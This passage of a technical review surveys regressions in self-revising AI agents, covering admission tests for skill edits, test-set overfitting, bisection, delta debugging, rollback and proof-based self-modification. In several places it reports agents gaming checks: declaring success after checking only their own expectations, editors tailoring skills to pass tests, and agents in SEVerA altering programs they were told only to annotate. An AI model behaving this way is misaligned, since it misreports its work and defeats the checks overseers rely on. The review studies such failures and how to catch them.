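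Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. Later commits changed or removed agent-written and human-written lines at similar overall rates, but made corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, to agent-written lines at a 49% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines.

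Two other studies suggest otherwise. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) found that later commits modified agents' lines at a 17% lower rate than human lines when every pull request counted equally, but found no significant difference when every line counted equally. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the modifications to agent code and 32.5% of those to human code. These figures suggest that agent code received about as many bug fixes as human code, or slightly fewer.

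Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, counted potential breaking changes in Python projects, such as renaming or removing a function that other programs might call. The table shows the percentage of changed files that contained one:

| Type of change | Agents | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All types studied | 3.45 | 7.40 |
| New features | 2.89 | 7.74 |
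| Bug fixes | 2.69 | 5.32 |
| Restructuring existing code | 6.72 | 4.36 |
| Routine upkeep | 9.35 | 4.95 |

Agents caused fewer potential breaks overall but more when they restructured or maintained existing code. The higher count matters for self-revising systems because they mostly change things that already exist. But the count includes deliberate changes and changes to functions that nobody else uses, so many of them may have broken nothing.

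The four studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A bug fix often repairs a new feature that never worked, and a programmer can remove an old function deliberately, so neither always indicates a regression. Three of the studies draw on the same collection of pull requests, mostly from the first half of 2025, so the results may not hold for the much stronger agents of late 2026.

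People and agents also made different changes under different checks. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests had no recorded human review. In Xia and Miller's data, maintenance of agent code relative to human code was about 6% higher for every additional 10 percentage points of changes that a project merged without review. Some of the apparent fragility of agent code may therefore come from weak review.

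### Cheap tests and cheap rewrites

Even if self-generated methods break more easily, a machine may be able to find and repair the damage much more quickly and cheaply. CAIA could regenerate all its C code in half an hour. In Orlanski and colleagues' experiments, extending a program by one stage cost between $0.20 and $3.17 on average, depending on the model. A developer could ask an agent for ten versions of a change and keep one that passes every old test, which would be far too expensive with human programmers.

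This works best for ordinary code, where one run of a test usually shows whether the code passes. Testing an agent costs more because its results vary from run to run. Bhardwaj estimates that one check of 50 scenarios can take 5,000 runs. At 50 cents a run, checking each proposed change would cost $2,500. Hand-built systems can also benefit from automatic tests, as GCC does, so automatic testing is an advantage of self-generated systems only if they use it more.

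An agent may also write the wrong tests or stop too early. Zeng and colleagues report that failing agents often declared success after checking their work only against their own expectations. More tests of that kind would not have revealed their faults.

Agents already fix many of their own faulty changes. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, the agent that made a faulty change also submitted 69.6% of the fixes. Xia and Miller, however, found that people made more than half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines.

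### A fair comparison

No study has yet measured regressions per change in comparable self-generated and hand-built systems. Rong He counted how many tasks a self-edit breaks, for example, but nobody asked programmers to make the same edits, so there are no human counts to compare.

A fair test would start with two systems that solve the same tasks equally well, one with human-written methods and one with methods it generated itself. The methods should be of similar length. Researchers would then make the same changes to both, such as adding a file format, replacing the model or deleting one instruction. After each change, they would rerun all the old tasks, several times if the results vary, and calculate

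average breakage = tasks broken, summed over all changes / tasks solved before each change, summed over all changes

If each system went through 20 changes, with 100 previously solved tasks at risk each time, each would have 2,000 chances to break a task. If the hand-built system lost 30 tasks and the self-generated one lost 48, their breakage rates would be 1.5% and 2.4%.

How fragile a system is could depend on who changes it as well as on who wrote its methods. Chen and colleagues had agents change human-written code, and Orlanski and colleagues had agents extend code the agents had written themselves, but the tasks and rules differed too much to compare the results. To separate the two effects, a study would need to have both people and agents change hand-built and self-generated systems.

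Researchers would also have to decide what counts as equal testing. Running the same tests on both systems would show how fragile the methods are. A comparison at equal budgets would be closer to the choice a developer faces, and it would let the self-generating system try more versions and discard more bad ones. That system might therefore be more reliable for the same money even if it breaks more often under the same tests.

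## How regression tests decide whether to accept a change

Before a self-revising system replaces a skill, prompt or program, it can run the proposed version on stored tests. Each test consists of an input, such as an old task, and a condition the result must meet. The system then accepts the change, returns it to the editor for repair, or rejects it and keeps the current version.

Suppose a skill for processing invoices has eight stored tests. An edited version that passes all eight replaces the old one. If the edited version fails one test because it no longer converts currencies, the editor can see that failure, restore the conversion and try again. If it fails six, starting again from the old version is probably easier.

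Many systems use a simpler test and accept any change that raises the average score on a fixed set of tasks. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often this rule lets regressions through. They used the SkillOpt method to edit skills for four models on five benchmarks. On OfficeQA Pro, accepted edits broke 39 to 46% of the tasks that the skill had solved before, depending on the model. On SearchQA, they broke only 2 to 6%. Some of these losses are probably due to chance.

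The replacement rule compares the old and new skill task by task and accepts an edit only if it meets three conditions. The gains must outweigh the losses, and each loss can count for more than a gain. The share of previously solved tasks that now fail must stay under a limit. A statistical test must also show that luck is an unlikely explanation for the gains. Suppose eight tasks change outcome, and each is equally likely to improve or get worse. Five or more would improve 36% of the time, so five gains and three losses are weak evidence that the edit helped. All eight would improve only 0.4% of the time, which makes eight gains much stronger evidence.

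With this rule, the regression rate fell to zero in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The rule itself limits regressions, so the final scores are better evidence that it helps. They were higher in all 20 combinations, by 8.7 points on average.

### Snapshots, reruns, step checks and fresh tests

The simplest regression test is a snapshot, which stores an old output and requires the new version to reproduce it exactly. This works for GCC's stage comparison, but an agent can word a correct answer in many ways. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) therefore recommends a frozen suite that checks for broken constraints instead, such as new factual errors or leaked private data.

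Yi and colleagues tested snapshots in 300 trial updates. The updated skills passed 97.2% of the tests used to check them, but only 71.0% when the inputs were reworded. With the more flexible tests of their own method, Self-Regression-Test, the skills passed 96.1% of the original tests and 90.3% of the reworded ones.

A system can also rerun old tasks and score them as before. Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, do this with up to 36 tasks, half of which the agent previously failed and half of which it passed. They first rerun the current skill library, because the old results may be out of date. A new library must then satisfy two conditions:

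(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0 and R ≤ R₀

F is the number of previously failed tasks that now pass, R is the number of previously passed tasks that now fail, and F₀ and R₀ are the same counts for the current library. Suppose F₀ is 2 and R₀ is 3. The test accepts a candidate with F = 6 and R = 3. It rejects one with F = 9 and R = 4, despite the larger net gain, because R exceeds R₀. Since R is only a count, a candidate could still break one task without raising R if another task recovered.

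On a benchmark of tasks with medical records, this procedure raised the pass rate of the model gpt-oss-120b from 40.6% to 88.8%. Without the admission test, the model did no better with self-written skills than with none. The procedure made about 3.7 times as many model calls during training as the simplest alternatives, almost all of them for testing.

Checking the steps an agent takes can reveal faults that don't show in its answers, such as the failure to remove duplicates in Yi and colleagues' example. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) also replaces the language model with a stand-in that gives preset responses, so developers can test the harness without the model's random variation. However, an agent may fail a test of its steps because it uses a new procedure, even when that procedure works as well as the old one.

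Finally, a model can write new tests for each proposed change. These tests can focus on what the edit altered, but they may rest on the same assumptions as the edit. *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026) uses a related check, in which a language model reads the old and new skill and judges whether useful rules have disappeared. This check takes little compute because no task has to run, but the model reviewer in Piao and colleagues' experiments predicted the effects of single edits poorly.

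Yi and colleagues compared several kinds of test on 600 edits, of which they had made half harmful and half harmless:

| Admission test | Harmful edits accepted | Harmless edits rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reruns of old tasks | 24% | 18% |
| One check written for each change | 21% | 16% |
| Stored tests of answers only | 20% | 13% |
| Self-Regression-Test | 11% | 8% |

Self-Regression-Test's F1 score fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on 150 edits that agents had actually proposed. F1 combines the share of harmful edits a method catches with the share of its rejections that are justified. Self-Regression-Test still scored higher than the checks written for each change (0.76) and the reruns (0.72).

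### How Self-Regression-Test works

For each skill, Self-Regression-Test stores up to 64 records of past runs, both successes and failures. A language model turns these into eight tests, with reworded versions of the original tasks as inputs. The tests are of three types:

- An outcome test requires a particular answer but allows equivalent wording. If a program can't decide whether two answers are equivalent, five language-model judges vote.
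- A trace test requires a step, such as converting units before calling a calculator.
- A negative test forbids something that went wrong in a past failure, such as giving an answer without evidence.

The model also labels each test as critical or as a warning. When the agent proposes an edit, the procedure is:

1. Run the edited skill on all eight inputs.
2. If every test passes, accept the edit.
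3. If more than half of the eight tests are critical tests that failed, reject the edit.
4. Otherwise, show the editor the failures and ask for a repair, then return to step 1 with the same tests.
5. If the edit still fails after three repairs, reject it.

The tests do not change during this loop. After every 50 rounds of updates, the model writes a new suite from recent runs of the accepted skill. It discards any new test that the accepted skill fails, which keeps out many faulty tests. But if an earlier edit broke something, this rule also discards any new test that would require it to work again.

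A skill merged from two others must pass the tests of both. To delete a skill, the system must show that the remaining library still passes that skill's tests. A new skill has no history, so the system accepts it without testing it. This gap is significant because additions made up 18% of proposals and can also cause regressions.

### Results with four update methods

Yi and colleagues combined Self-Regression-Test with four existing methods for updating skills, using the model GPT-5.1. They measured retained accuracy on held-out old tasks and adaptation accuracy on new ones, after 600 or 1,000 rounds of updates. The table gives averages over the four methods:

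| Benchmark | Retained accuracy without → with tests (%) | Adaptation accuracy without → with tests (%) | Erosion without → with tests (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifelong AgentBench | 49.2 → 59.9 | 58.3 → 57.0 | 17.0 → 6.6 |
| SealQA | 23.3 → 33.6 | 39.4 → 38.6 | 13.6 → 4.8 |
| OfficeQA Pro | 55.4 → 63.9 | 67.6 → 66.7 | 11.2 → 3.6 |

In the 12 combinations of method and benchmark, retained accuracy rose by 8.3 to 11.4 points and adaptation accuracy fell by 0.8 to 1.5 points. The direction of these changes is unlikely to be due to chance, because it was the same in every combination and held when the researchers repeated the comparison with matched proposals and five random seeds. Testing increased the running time by 11 to 16%.

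The system achieved this while accepting most changes. In the six combinations where Yi and colleagues counted decisions, it accepted 75% of proposals immediately and sent 17% for repair, about three-quarters of which eventually passed. It rejected 12% in total.

They also applied the procedure to 204 past changes in a public collection of skills, using only information from before each change. Later fixes showed that 23 of the changes had broken older behaviour. Self-Regression-Test would have rejected 7 of these, sent 4 for repair and accepted the other 12. The changes it rejected were about six times as likely to need a later fix as those it accepted, so its warnings were useful even though it missed about half of the regressions.

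The tests also help people review edits. Eighteen graduate students correctly judged whether edits were harmful 54.8% of the time when they saw only the changed text, and 84.6% of the time when they also saw the tests and their results. The median review time was 95 seconds without the tests and 61 seconds with them.

### Why the tests should stay the same during repair

Self-Regression-Test keeps its tests from one edit to the next and gives the editor a chance to repair failures. To separate these effects, Yi and colleagues switched each on and off while keeping the proposed edits the same. They used Lifelong AgentBench and an update method called SkillRL:

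| Tests | Repair | Erosion (points) | Adaptation accuracy (%) | Added running time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four new tests per edit | No | 9.2 | 57.4 | 12.3% |
| Four new tests per edit | Yes | 8.9 | 60.4 | 14.0% |
| Eight new tests per edit | No | 7.4 | 57.6 | 21.0% |
| Eight new tests per edit | Yes | 7.1 | 60.8 | 23.1% |
| Eight stored tests | No | 7.6 | 57.7 | 12.3% |
| Eight stored tests | Yes | 7.3 | 60.9 | 14.0% |

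Repair lets the system keep useful edits that it would otherwise reject. It raised adaptation accuracy by about 3 points and barely changed erosion. Storing the tests mainly saves money, because eight stored tests cost as much as four new ones and protect about as well as eight new ones.

Accepted edits cause more regressions when the tests can change during repair. With frozen tests, 9% of the edits accepted after repair caused a regression on held-out old tasks. This rose to 13% when the model wrote new tests from the skill's history at each attempt, and to 24% when it also took the proposed edit into account. Each new suite may be easier than the last, which gives a bad edit another chance to pass, and a model that bases its tests on the edit may fail to test what the edit broke.

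Across all accepted edits, including those that needed no repair, 6.0% still caused a regression with frozen tests.

### Limiting change instead of testing it

A system can also try to prevent regressions by limiting how far each version moves from the last. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* calls this Capability-Preserving Evolution (CPE). It chooses the version that minimises

error on new tasks + λ × departure from what old tasks rely on

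where λ sets how much weight to give preservation. Suppose version A has an error of 0.20 and a departure of 0.3, while version B has an error of 0.24 and a departure of 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 0.23 and 0.25, so the system chooses A. With λ = 0.5, they are 0.35 and 0.29, and it chooses B.

For small changes to model weights, the damage to old tasks has an upper limit proportional to 1/λ². Once λ is large, doubling it cuts this limit to a quarter but also roughly halves the size of each update, so the model learns less from it.

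CPE merges related skills in a library limited to 30 and protects those that have often been useful. The researchers had two models learn skills for algebra, geometry and number theory in turn. Final accuracy was 0.3 to 2.6 points higher with CPE than without it. The smaller gains could be due to chance, although accuracy was higher with CPE in all six comparisons. In a similar experiment with stored notes on strategy, learning a new subject lowered accuracy on old ones from 83.9% to 81.6% without CPE and to 83.3% with it.

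Yi and colleagues compared CPE with replay and with their own tests:

| Method | Erosion (points) | Adaptation accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 18.7 | 62.4 |
| Replay of 512 old examples | 13.1 | 58.5 |
| CPE, λ = 0.3 | 11.2 | 56.6 |
| CPE, λ = 0.7 | 7.9 | 49.1 |
| Self-Regression-Test | 7.3 | 60.9 |

The stronger CPE setting prevented almost as much erosion as the tests but reduced adaptation by 13 points. Limiting change can also block large, harmless rewrites. Yi and colleagues describe CPE as limiting how much a skill changes, so their comparison may understate the benefit of the original method, which protects useful skills.

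### How much the tests leave unprotected

Yi and colleagues derive an upper limit on the erosion that one accepted edit can cause. Suppose n old tasks depend on a skill, each scored from 0 to 1, and the tests cover c of them. If passing the tests guarantees that no covered task gets worse, each covered task loses at most 0. Each uncovered task can lose at most 1. Therefore

erosion ≤ (c × 0 + (n − c) × 1) / n = 1 − c/n

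If the tests cover 43 of 50 tasks, or 86%, an accepted edit can lower average accuracy on those 50 tasks by at most 14 points. The limit applies to each edit separately, so the losses from several edits can add up to more.

The derivation assumes that the tests are never wrong about a covered task, that only one skill changes at a time, and that the developer knows which tasks the tests cover. In practice, Yi and colleagues count a task as covered if it resembles a test input, guessing that the two depend on the same behaviour.

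If a covered task can get worse with probability ε even though the tests pass, the limit on expected erosion becomes

1 − coverage + ε × coverage

Yi and colleagues measured ε at 2.5% for tests checked by a program and 7% for tests judged by language models. With 86% coverage, these values raise the limit from 14 points to about 16 for program-checked tests and about 20 for model-judged tests.

In their measurements, a task that the regression tests didn't cover got worse after 18% of accepted edits, compared with 4.0% for a covered task. Covered tasks still accounted for 58% of all erosion because there were many more of them. Covering every task would therefore not have eliminated regressions, though some of these losses may be random variation between runs.

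Coverage also declines as a system's work changes. With tests that never changed, coverage was 71% and erosion was 10.6 points. Rewriting the tests every 50 rounds raised coverage to 86% and cut erosion to 7.3 points, but added 14.0% to the running time. Rewriting them after every update cut erosion to 6.9 points and added 23.5%.

Experiments by Moll and colleagues may show damage outside the tests' coverage. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, their procedure raised accuracy on one medical benchmark from 20.4% to 30.9%, but accuracy fell from 83.6% to 67.0% on types of task that the procedure had never used for testing. The results on those tasks varied widely between runs, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

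### The chance of missing a fault

If a fault affects a fraction f of inputs, and a suite has k tests with independently chosen inputs, the probability that every test misses it is

(1 − f)^k

If a fault affects 10% of inputs, the probability that eight tests all miss it is 0.9^8, or about 43%. Twelve tests miss it 28% of the time, and it takes 22 to bring the probability below 10%. If the fault affects only 1% of inputs, eight tests miss it 92% of the time.

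Real test inputs are not independent, so eight similar inputs can be little better than one. Tests based on past failures may find a recurring fault more often than random ones would. Among Yi and colleagues' 600 edits, Self-Regression-Test missed 14% of those that made a skill too narrow when it used eight tests per skill, and 9% when it used twelve. But the extra tests did not improve the sum of retained and adaptation accuracy, which was 116.0 with four tests, 119.9 with eight and 119.8 with twelve.

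Random failures also affect the decision, because the procedure runs each test only once per attempt. If a sound skill passes each test 95% of the time, it passes all eight only 66% of the time, so about a third of harmless edits would fail at least one test by chance. The repair loop retries these edits, but it also gives harmful edits more chances to pass by chance.

Repeating tests helps a system decide whether to accept a change. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) describes a system that tests each skill update several times and limits how many consistent regressions the update may cause. On two benchmarks, using only one run per test lowered final scores by 1.6 to 9.7 points for five of six combinations of model and benchmark. Removing the limit on regressions lowered scores by 6.4 points on average. Bhardwaj reduces the number of runs by stopping as soon as the results are clear enough, which saved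 78% of the runs in one set of experiments.

### When the tests are wrong

Regression tests that preserve old behaviour also preserve any mistakes in it. Yi and colleagues recorded faulty outputs of 60 skills as the expected results in tests, then proposed the correct fix for each. The tests blocked 31% of the fixes. In 9% of cases, the repair loop turned the fix back into the original fault.

They then added a rule that removes an outcome test if it contradicts an answer known to be correct. Blocked fixes fell to 8% and reversed fixes to 2%. The rule doesn't help if the reference answer is missing or wrong. Faulty tests blocked valid fixes less often in the main experiments, accounting for 7 of the 200 rejections the researchers inspected.

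Language-model judges can also be wrong. With GPT-5.1 as the only judge, the system accepted 16% of harmful edits and rejected 14% of harmless ones. With five judges from three model families, these error rates fell to 11% and 8%. The five judges agreed with human reviewers on 86% of a sample of 400 items.

It also helps if one model writes the tests and another uses the skills. Yi and colleagues tried 25 pairings of five models, and each model did worst at using the skills when it had also written the tests. A model probably misses the same problems in both roles.

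### Changes that separate tests can't check

Tests for one skill can miss regressions that occur when several skills change at once. Yi and colleagues found this in cases where two edited skills shared a helper. They added a joint check, which runs after both edits on inputs that use the shared helper. It caught 71% of the regressions that the separate tests had missed, and the share of cases in which both skills broke fell from 8.9% to 3.1%.

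The joint check caught only 52% of the missed regressions in groups of five skills that shared helpers, tools or stored data. Five skills have ten possible pairs, and some faults occur only when three or more skills interact or when actions happen in a particular order. Even with two skills, the check caught 53% of faults involving shared memory, because some appeared only when one skill wrote data before the other read it.

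Edits are also harder to test if their effects last beyond the test. Self-Regression-Test resets the environment before each run, so it can miss a skill whose leftover settings disrupt the next task. It accepted 34% of harmful edits of this kind and 47% of edits that caused an irreversible action, such as sending a message before checking it. An admission test can keep such a skill out of the library, but it can't recall a message the skill has already sent.

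### How repeated selection wears out a test set

A test set gradually loses its value if a system uses it to choose one change after another. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, separate three causes:

- The best of several candidates is often partly lucky, as in SICA's choice of its next parent.
- Over many rounds, some useless changes will pass by chance. If each has a 5% chance, at least one of 14 independent ones will pass 51% of the time.
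- Each result tells the editor something about the test set, so later changes can fit its peculiarities.

Using new test tasks in every round would solve only the third problem. Sun and colleagues instead keep one test set, tell the editor only whether a change was accepted, and require stronger evidence as the search continues. They divide a total error allowance, such as 5%, among all the comparisons that any sequence of decisions could produce. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) also spreads one error allowance over a series of self-modifications.

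Sun and colleagues tested their method, REUSE, on a program that classifies forest land. In each of 30 searches, a language model proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds, and the system chose between them with the same 2,000 examples. A separate set of 50,000 examples showed whether each accepted change had really helped:

| Selection rule | Accepted changes per search | Accepted changes that did not help, all searches | Final gain in accuracy (points) |
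| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest score in each round | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Error allowance split equally over all comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

REUSE avoided useless changes without reducing the final gain. The simplest rule ended with just as large a gain even though 19% of the changes it accepted did not help, so those changes did little harm here. Sun and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which reusing benchmarks led to less overfitting than the worst-case theory predicts.

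The problem is likely to be worse for agents, whose test sets are often much smaller. With eight candidates and a total error allowance of 5%, REUSE limits the error rate of each first-round comparison to 0.16%. To meet even that limit, a candidate that loses no tasks must gain at least ten. On a suite of 50 tasks, this is an improvement of 20 percentage points, so REUSE would reject most useful changes. It also tests only for average improvement, so a change can pass while breaking some old tasks.

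Self-Regression-Test gives its editor far more information than REUSE does, because a repair needs details of what failed. The editor could use these details to fit the tests without fixing the skill. Edits accepted without repair passed 96.4% of their own tests and 91.8% of tests on related but different tasks. After three repairs, the figures were 92.8% and 85.6%, so the gap grew from 4.6 to 7.2 points.

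Replacing the tests every 50 rounds limits how long an editor can tailor changes to any one test, but it also removes some of the original protection. By the end, the suites covered only 78% of the kinds of behaviour they had protected at the start. Keeping the critical tests through each replacement raised this to 91%, but left those tests exposed to the editor for longer.

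## How to find, undo or rule out a harmful change

Some regressions get past every admission test and go unnoticed for many generations, until a user finds that an old task no longer works. If the system has stored all its versions, the developer can find the harmful change among 1,000 accepted ones in about ten rounds of testing.

### Searching the stored versions

This search, known as bisection, starts from an early version that solves the task, say version 0, and a late one that fails it, say version 1,000. The developer tests the version halfway between them. If version 500 solves the task, the harmful change came later, and the next version to test is 750. If version 500 fails, the next is 250. Each round halves the number of changes left to check, so ten rounds can search 1,024 changes. In *git bisect primer*, bjdean counts 5 rounds for 32 versions and 20 for a million. The version-control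 program Git has a command that chooses the versions and can run the test automatically. In a branching archive like that of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the search follows the failing version's line of ancestors.

Bisection finds the first harmful change only if the task stayed broken afterwards. Suppose change 300 breaks the task, change 350 repairs it and change 800 breaks it again. The search tests versions 500 and 750, which both pass, and ends at change 800. It finds the cause of the current failure but misses the earlier one at change 300.

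Bisection also requires that the stored versions still run. Git can skip the ones that don't, but if they are next to the harmful change, the search can only narrow it down to a group of changes. The regression may also have no single cause. If twenty changes each lowered the success rate by 2 points, bisection will identify only the one that took the rate below the developer's threshold.

Random outcomes mean the search needs more runs, because a test can fail for reasons unrelated to any change. *Debugging Flaky Tests using Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (2023) calls such tests flaky. Suppose an agent solved a task 90% of the time before the harmful change and 10% of the time after it. With one run per version, each verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong, and after one wrong verdict the search stays in the wrong half of the versions. In a search with ten steps, all ten verdicts will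 be right only 35% of the time. Taking the majority of five runs per version raises this to 92% but requires 50 runs instead of ten.

Smaller drops take many more runs to trace. If the success rate fell from 80% to 60%, the developer would need roughly 100 runs per version, or 1,000 in all, for a 90% chance of finding the harmful change. The developer can check the result by retesting the two versions where the search ended many times. If the search went wrong, they will perform equally well or equally badly.

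### Faults that need a combination of changes

Sometimes two changes are harmless separately but break a task together. Say an agent has 30 seconds for a task. Change 3 raises the number of retries for a failed web request from 2 to 5, and change 6 raises the wait before each retry from 5 seconds to 10. With either change alone, the total wait is at most 25 seconds, but with both it can reach 50. Bisection would find only change 6, which is harmless without change 3.

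Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, introduced delta debugging, which can find both. It also works when the changes have no useful order, for example if an agent rewrites thirty parts of its harness at once:

1. Split the changes into two halves and apply each half separately to the old version.
2. If one half makes the task fail, return to step 1 with only that half.
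3. If both halves pass, the fault needs changes from both. Search each half in turn, keeping all of the other half applied.
4. Stop when the part under search contains a single change.

The search for the retry fault among eight changes goes as follows. The example is Zeller's, with test 8 added to confirm that change 6 does not also need change 5.

| Test | Changes applied | Result | Conclusion |
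| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1–4 | Passes | This half is not enough |
| 2 | 5–8 | Passes | The fault needs both halves |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 5–8 | Passes | Look at 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 3, 4 and 5–8 | Fails | One or both of 3 and 4 matter |
| 5 | 3 and 5–8 | Fails | Change 3 is part of the fault |
| 6 | 1–4, 5 and 6 | Fails | One or both of 5 and 6 matter |
| 7 | 1–4 and 5 | Passes | Change 5 is not enough |
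| 8 | 1–4 and 6 | Fails | Change 6 is the other part |

Even if the failure occurs only when all the changes are present, the search takes fewer than two tests per change. The search assumes that adding more changes never stops the failure, that the failure has only one cause, and that every combination of changes produces a program that runs. If there are two independent causes, the search finds one, which the developer can undo before searching again.

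In real code, many combinations of changes do not run because one change depends on another that is missing. Zeller's algorithm therefore allows a third test result, "unresolved", besides pass and fail. When too many tests are unresolved, it divides the changes into smaller groups, since a version that differs less from a working one is more likely to run.

Zeller tried this on the debugging program GDB, whose new release no longer worked with Zeller's graphical interface. Between the two releases, 178,000 lines had changed, which Zeller's tool divided into 8,721 separate edits. The search took 470 tests and 48 hours. Grouping the edits by directory, file or variable cut this to 289 tests and 20 hours. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* reports that also grouping them by function cut it to 97 tests and about 4 hours. The cause was a one-line change that made GDB begin a message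 with "Argument list" instead of "Arguments", which the interface could not read.

A developer should still check the changes that delta debugging reports. *Localization of real world regression Bugs using single execution* (2015) cites a study of real regressions in Unix tools in which only about two-thirds of the reported changes were related to the bug. *RegMiner* (2021) lists several later variants of delta debugging, including a probabilistic one that aims to be faster and more accurate.

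Delta debugging should suit prompts and skills fairly well, because a model can process almost any combination of old and new sentences, though some will contradict each other. But if each of 97 tests needs five runs, the search takes 485 runs. Delta debugging suits model weights much less well. Bisection can find the harmful training update, but finding the responsible examples requires retraining the model for each combination tested.

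### Undoing a change that later methods rely on

Developers can remove a harmful change once they have identified it. Zeller describes a procedure that compiler developers at Cray Research used in the 1990s. When a regression test failed, a tool applied the recent changes one by one until the test failed again, then isolated the last change applied so that everyone else could keep working.

Undoing a harmful change is harder in a bootstrapped system, because the system may have used the bad method to produce later methods. Suppose change 412 of 1,000 gave an agent a currency converter that rounds too early. Change 530 added an invoice skill that calls the converter. Change 610 added a note, based on the invoice skill's results, that totals are often a few cents off and that the agent should ignore small differences.

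Going back to version 411 removes all three changes but also loses 586 others. Deleting only the converter breaks the invoice skill. Restoring the old converter fixes the invoices but leaves the note in place, so the agent will overlook real errors.

For each method, the system has to record which other methods it calls, which version wrote it and which past runs it drew on, so that the developer can undo only what is necessary. The developer can then follow the links from change 412, restore the old converter, retest the invoice skill and have the agent rewrite the note from new runs. Methods with no link to the converter can stay.

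If the fault was in the generator, the developer can follow the links to everything the system has written since. They then have to go back to the last sound generator and use it to redo the later changes, testing each one. If every stored generator has the fault, they need an independent one, as in Wheeler's test for compilers. To repair damaged model weights, the developer similarly has to return to weights saved before the damage and repeat the later training without the examples that the damaged model wrote.

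The success-story algorithm, which *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes as earlier practical work, undoes the newest changes first. No remaining method can then depend on a removed change, so the algorithm doesn't need to track dependencies. From time to time, it compares the average reward since each change with the average since the previous change. Suppose a system earns 100 points in its first 100 hours, 150 in the 100 hours after change A, and 50 in the 50 hours after change B. It has earned 1.2 points per hour since the start, 1.33 since A and 1.0 since B, so the algorithm undoes B and keeps A. But the algorithm measures only total reward, so it can keep a change that breaks a rare task.

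### What to store for a rollback

Saving the skills alone is not enough to restore an old version:

| What to store | Why |
| --- | --- |
| Rules, skills and prompts | They may call or refer to one another |
| Harness and editing procedure | An old skill may expect tools or formats that a newer harness lacks |
| Model weights or exact model version, with settings | A skill tuned for one model can make another perform much worse, as Jin and colleagues found |
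| Notes, training examples and records of runs | They show which later methods came from faulty results |
| Tests, grading program and past scores | Without them, a new score is not comparable with an old one |
| Compilers, libraries and other outside software | CAIA's unchanged code stopped building on newer Linux systems |

A single version number should identify the whole set, so that nobody combines last month's skills with this month's harness by accident. Customers' orders and other records of real events should be stored separately, or a rollback will delete them too.

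The model is often the hardest part of an agent to keep. If it runs on another company's servers, that company can withdraw it, and the developer can then no longer run old versions of the agent as they were. Before that happens, the developer can at least test the stored versions with the replacement model.

### Proving a change useful before making it

A rollback comes after the damage. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would instead prove each change worthwhile first:

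1. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a program that searches for proofs.
2. It has axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, the costs of its actions, its goal and what it knows about its environment.
3. While the solver works, the other program searches for a possible rewrite and a proof that making it now is better than leaving the code alone.
4. When it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its code, including the proof searcher.

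A typical goal is to maximise the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life. The proof must then establish

expected reward after the rewrite > expected reward without it

The right-hand side includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a small improvement doesn't qualify if waiting is likely to yield more reward. The left-hand side includes a rewrite's effects on all future rewrites, which guards against changes that raise rewards now but damage the machine's ability to improve later.

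A Gödel machine's rewrites can still cause regressions. A rewrite that breaks a task worth 1 point and solves a new one worth 3 counts as an improvement because the total score rises. In an extreme example from Schmidhuber, if repeating one simple action forever yielded the most reward, the machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. It would protect old tasks only as far as losing them would lower its score under its stated goal.

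The proofs are also hard to obtain. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some useful rewrites because it can't prove they help. Schmidhuber replies that people face the same limits, but people can also adopt a change because it did well in tests, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

A more practical obstacle is the time the search takes. Schmidhuber's initial search tries short programs that generate proofs, and gives each program time in proportion to its prior probability. With 10 possible instructions, any particular program of 20 instructions has a probability of 10^−20, so the search could take about 10^20 times as long as running that program alone. For a program that runs in a microsecond, that is about three million years. Schmidhuber expected developers to shorten the search by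 supplying useful theorems at the start.

It is unclear what the axioms should be for an agent based on a language model, because they would have to describe how a new sentence in a prompt affects the model's answers to future requests. Some changes avoid this problem, such as making part of the proof searcher twice as fast, which is almost certainly worthwhile whatever the exact goal. Even then, false axioms can lead to a false conclusion. If they state that a disk never fills up, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

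### Agents that must satisfy a specification

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves a new agent's output will always meet conditions that a person has written down. This guarantee is weaker than a proof that the new agent is better than the last one, but the system works with current language models.

In one experiment, the agent adds annotations to a program to help a verifier prove it correct. Some agents cheat by changing the program itself. SEVerA prevents this by guarding each call to the model:

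1. The model proposes an output.
2. A checker tests whether it is the original program with only annotations added.
3. If it isn't, the model learns which condition it broke and tries again, up to five attempts in total.
4. If every attempt fails, a simple fallback returns the original program unchanged.

In SEVerA, a planning model combines guarded model calls into a complete agent, written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier has already proved that each call's fallback meets the call's conditions, so the conditions hold even if retraining ruins the model. SEVerA discards any agent that the verifier can't prove correct, trains the models inside the rest where it can, and returns the agent with the highest score.

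The table compares SEVerA with a version that ignored the specification. The first two benchmarks are about annotating programs. In τ²-bench, the agent serves customers and must follow company policy whenever it uses a tool. All figures are percentages of held-out tasks:

| Benchmark | Solved without specification | Solved with it | Violations without it | Violations with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
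| HumanEvalDafny | 84.8 | 97.0 | 5.1 | 0 |
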